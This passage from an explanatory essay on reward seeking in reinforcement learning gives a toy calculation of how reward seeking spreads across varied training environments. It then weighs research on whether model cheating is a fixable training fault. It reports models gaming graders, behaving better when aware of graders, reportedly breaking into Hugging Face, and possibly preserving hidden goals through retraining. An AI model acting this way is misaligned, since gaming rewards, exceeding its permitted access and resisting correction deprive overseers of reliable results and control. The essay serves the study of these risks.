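To see how variety matters, suppose that a model seeks reward in 1% of its attempts at first. These attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of reward seeking by the ratio of these success rates, 4/3. Suppose also that after five rounds in an environment, the model has learned the skill it needs there and succeeds 80% of the time without seeking reward. If the model trains in only one environment, reward seeking loses its advantage after five rounds, when it accounts for about 4% of attempts. If the model instead rotates through ten environments that need different skills, it practises each skill only once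 every ten rounds, while reward seeking carries over between environments and keeps its advantage throughout. By the sixteenth round, the model seeks reward in about half of its attempts, although it has practised each skill no more than twice.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) turns arguments of this kind into measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on different reinforcement learning set-ups.

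In the example with ten environments, reward seeking keeps its advantage because the model gets little practice at each skill. With enough practice in every environment, the proper skills would catch up and reward seeking would stop spreading, though nothing in the equation would then reduce it. The argument also applies to any other general strategy, such as careful reasoning or doing what the user meant. Reward seeking gains an advantage over doing what the user meant only where the grader and the user disagree. More accurate graders would weaken the pressure toward reward seeking, but a wider variety of environments with the same graders might strengthen it.

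### A passing fault or a consequence of the reward

On an optimistic reading, the cheating is a fault in how developers currently set up training. Rewards can teach a model that blatant cheating is bad, just as they can teach it that a correct answer is good. Developers can repair faulty tests, lower the score of answers that cheat, or wait to see an answer's consequences before scoring it, as hindsight simulation does. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since customers do not want code that only appears to work. Even Byrnes accepts that such retraining works for now.

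There is some evidence that good behaviour can spread as bad behaviour does. OpenAI trained a model on realistic situations in health, education, law and other fields that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found signs that a small amount of this training could improve behaviour more broadly. In the Anthropic experiment, preventing the model from cheating in training also prevented the wider bad behaviour.

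The opposing view is that training on any reward leads to reward seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising bad behaviour may only teach a model what the grader checks in that situation. They cite a study by Schoen and colleagues in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of cases that models trained on internet-scale data still game rewards and can make the problem worse.

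Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He argues that training had surely never rewarded a break-in, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If he is right, removing every action that once earned an undeserved reward would not have prevented the break-in. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well. It adds that their motives are still somewhat incoherent, so a model that cheats on one task may not be pursuing reward in everything it does.

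How easily developers can correct a reward-seeking model depends largely on why it seeks reward. If it pursues a high score for its own sake, developers can still change its behaviour by changing the score. If it pursues a high score now in order to achieve something else later, it has a reason to preserve that later goal through any retraining. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the researchers behind the o3 experiment, gives this second case as the strongest reason to expect that reward-seeking models will be harder to align, but treats the question as open.

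The optimistic reading is well supported for cheating that developers can see, but not for reward seeking, because both readings predict a fall in visible cheating. A better test would measure the grader gap in the same model before and after safety training. If the model cheated less but its gap stayed as large, the training would have taught it more about its graders without making it care more about the harm.
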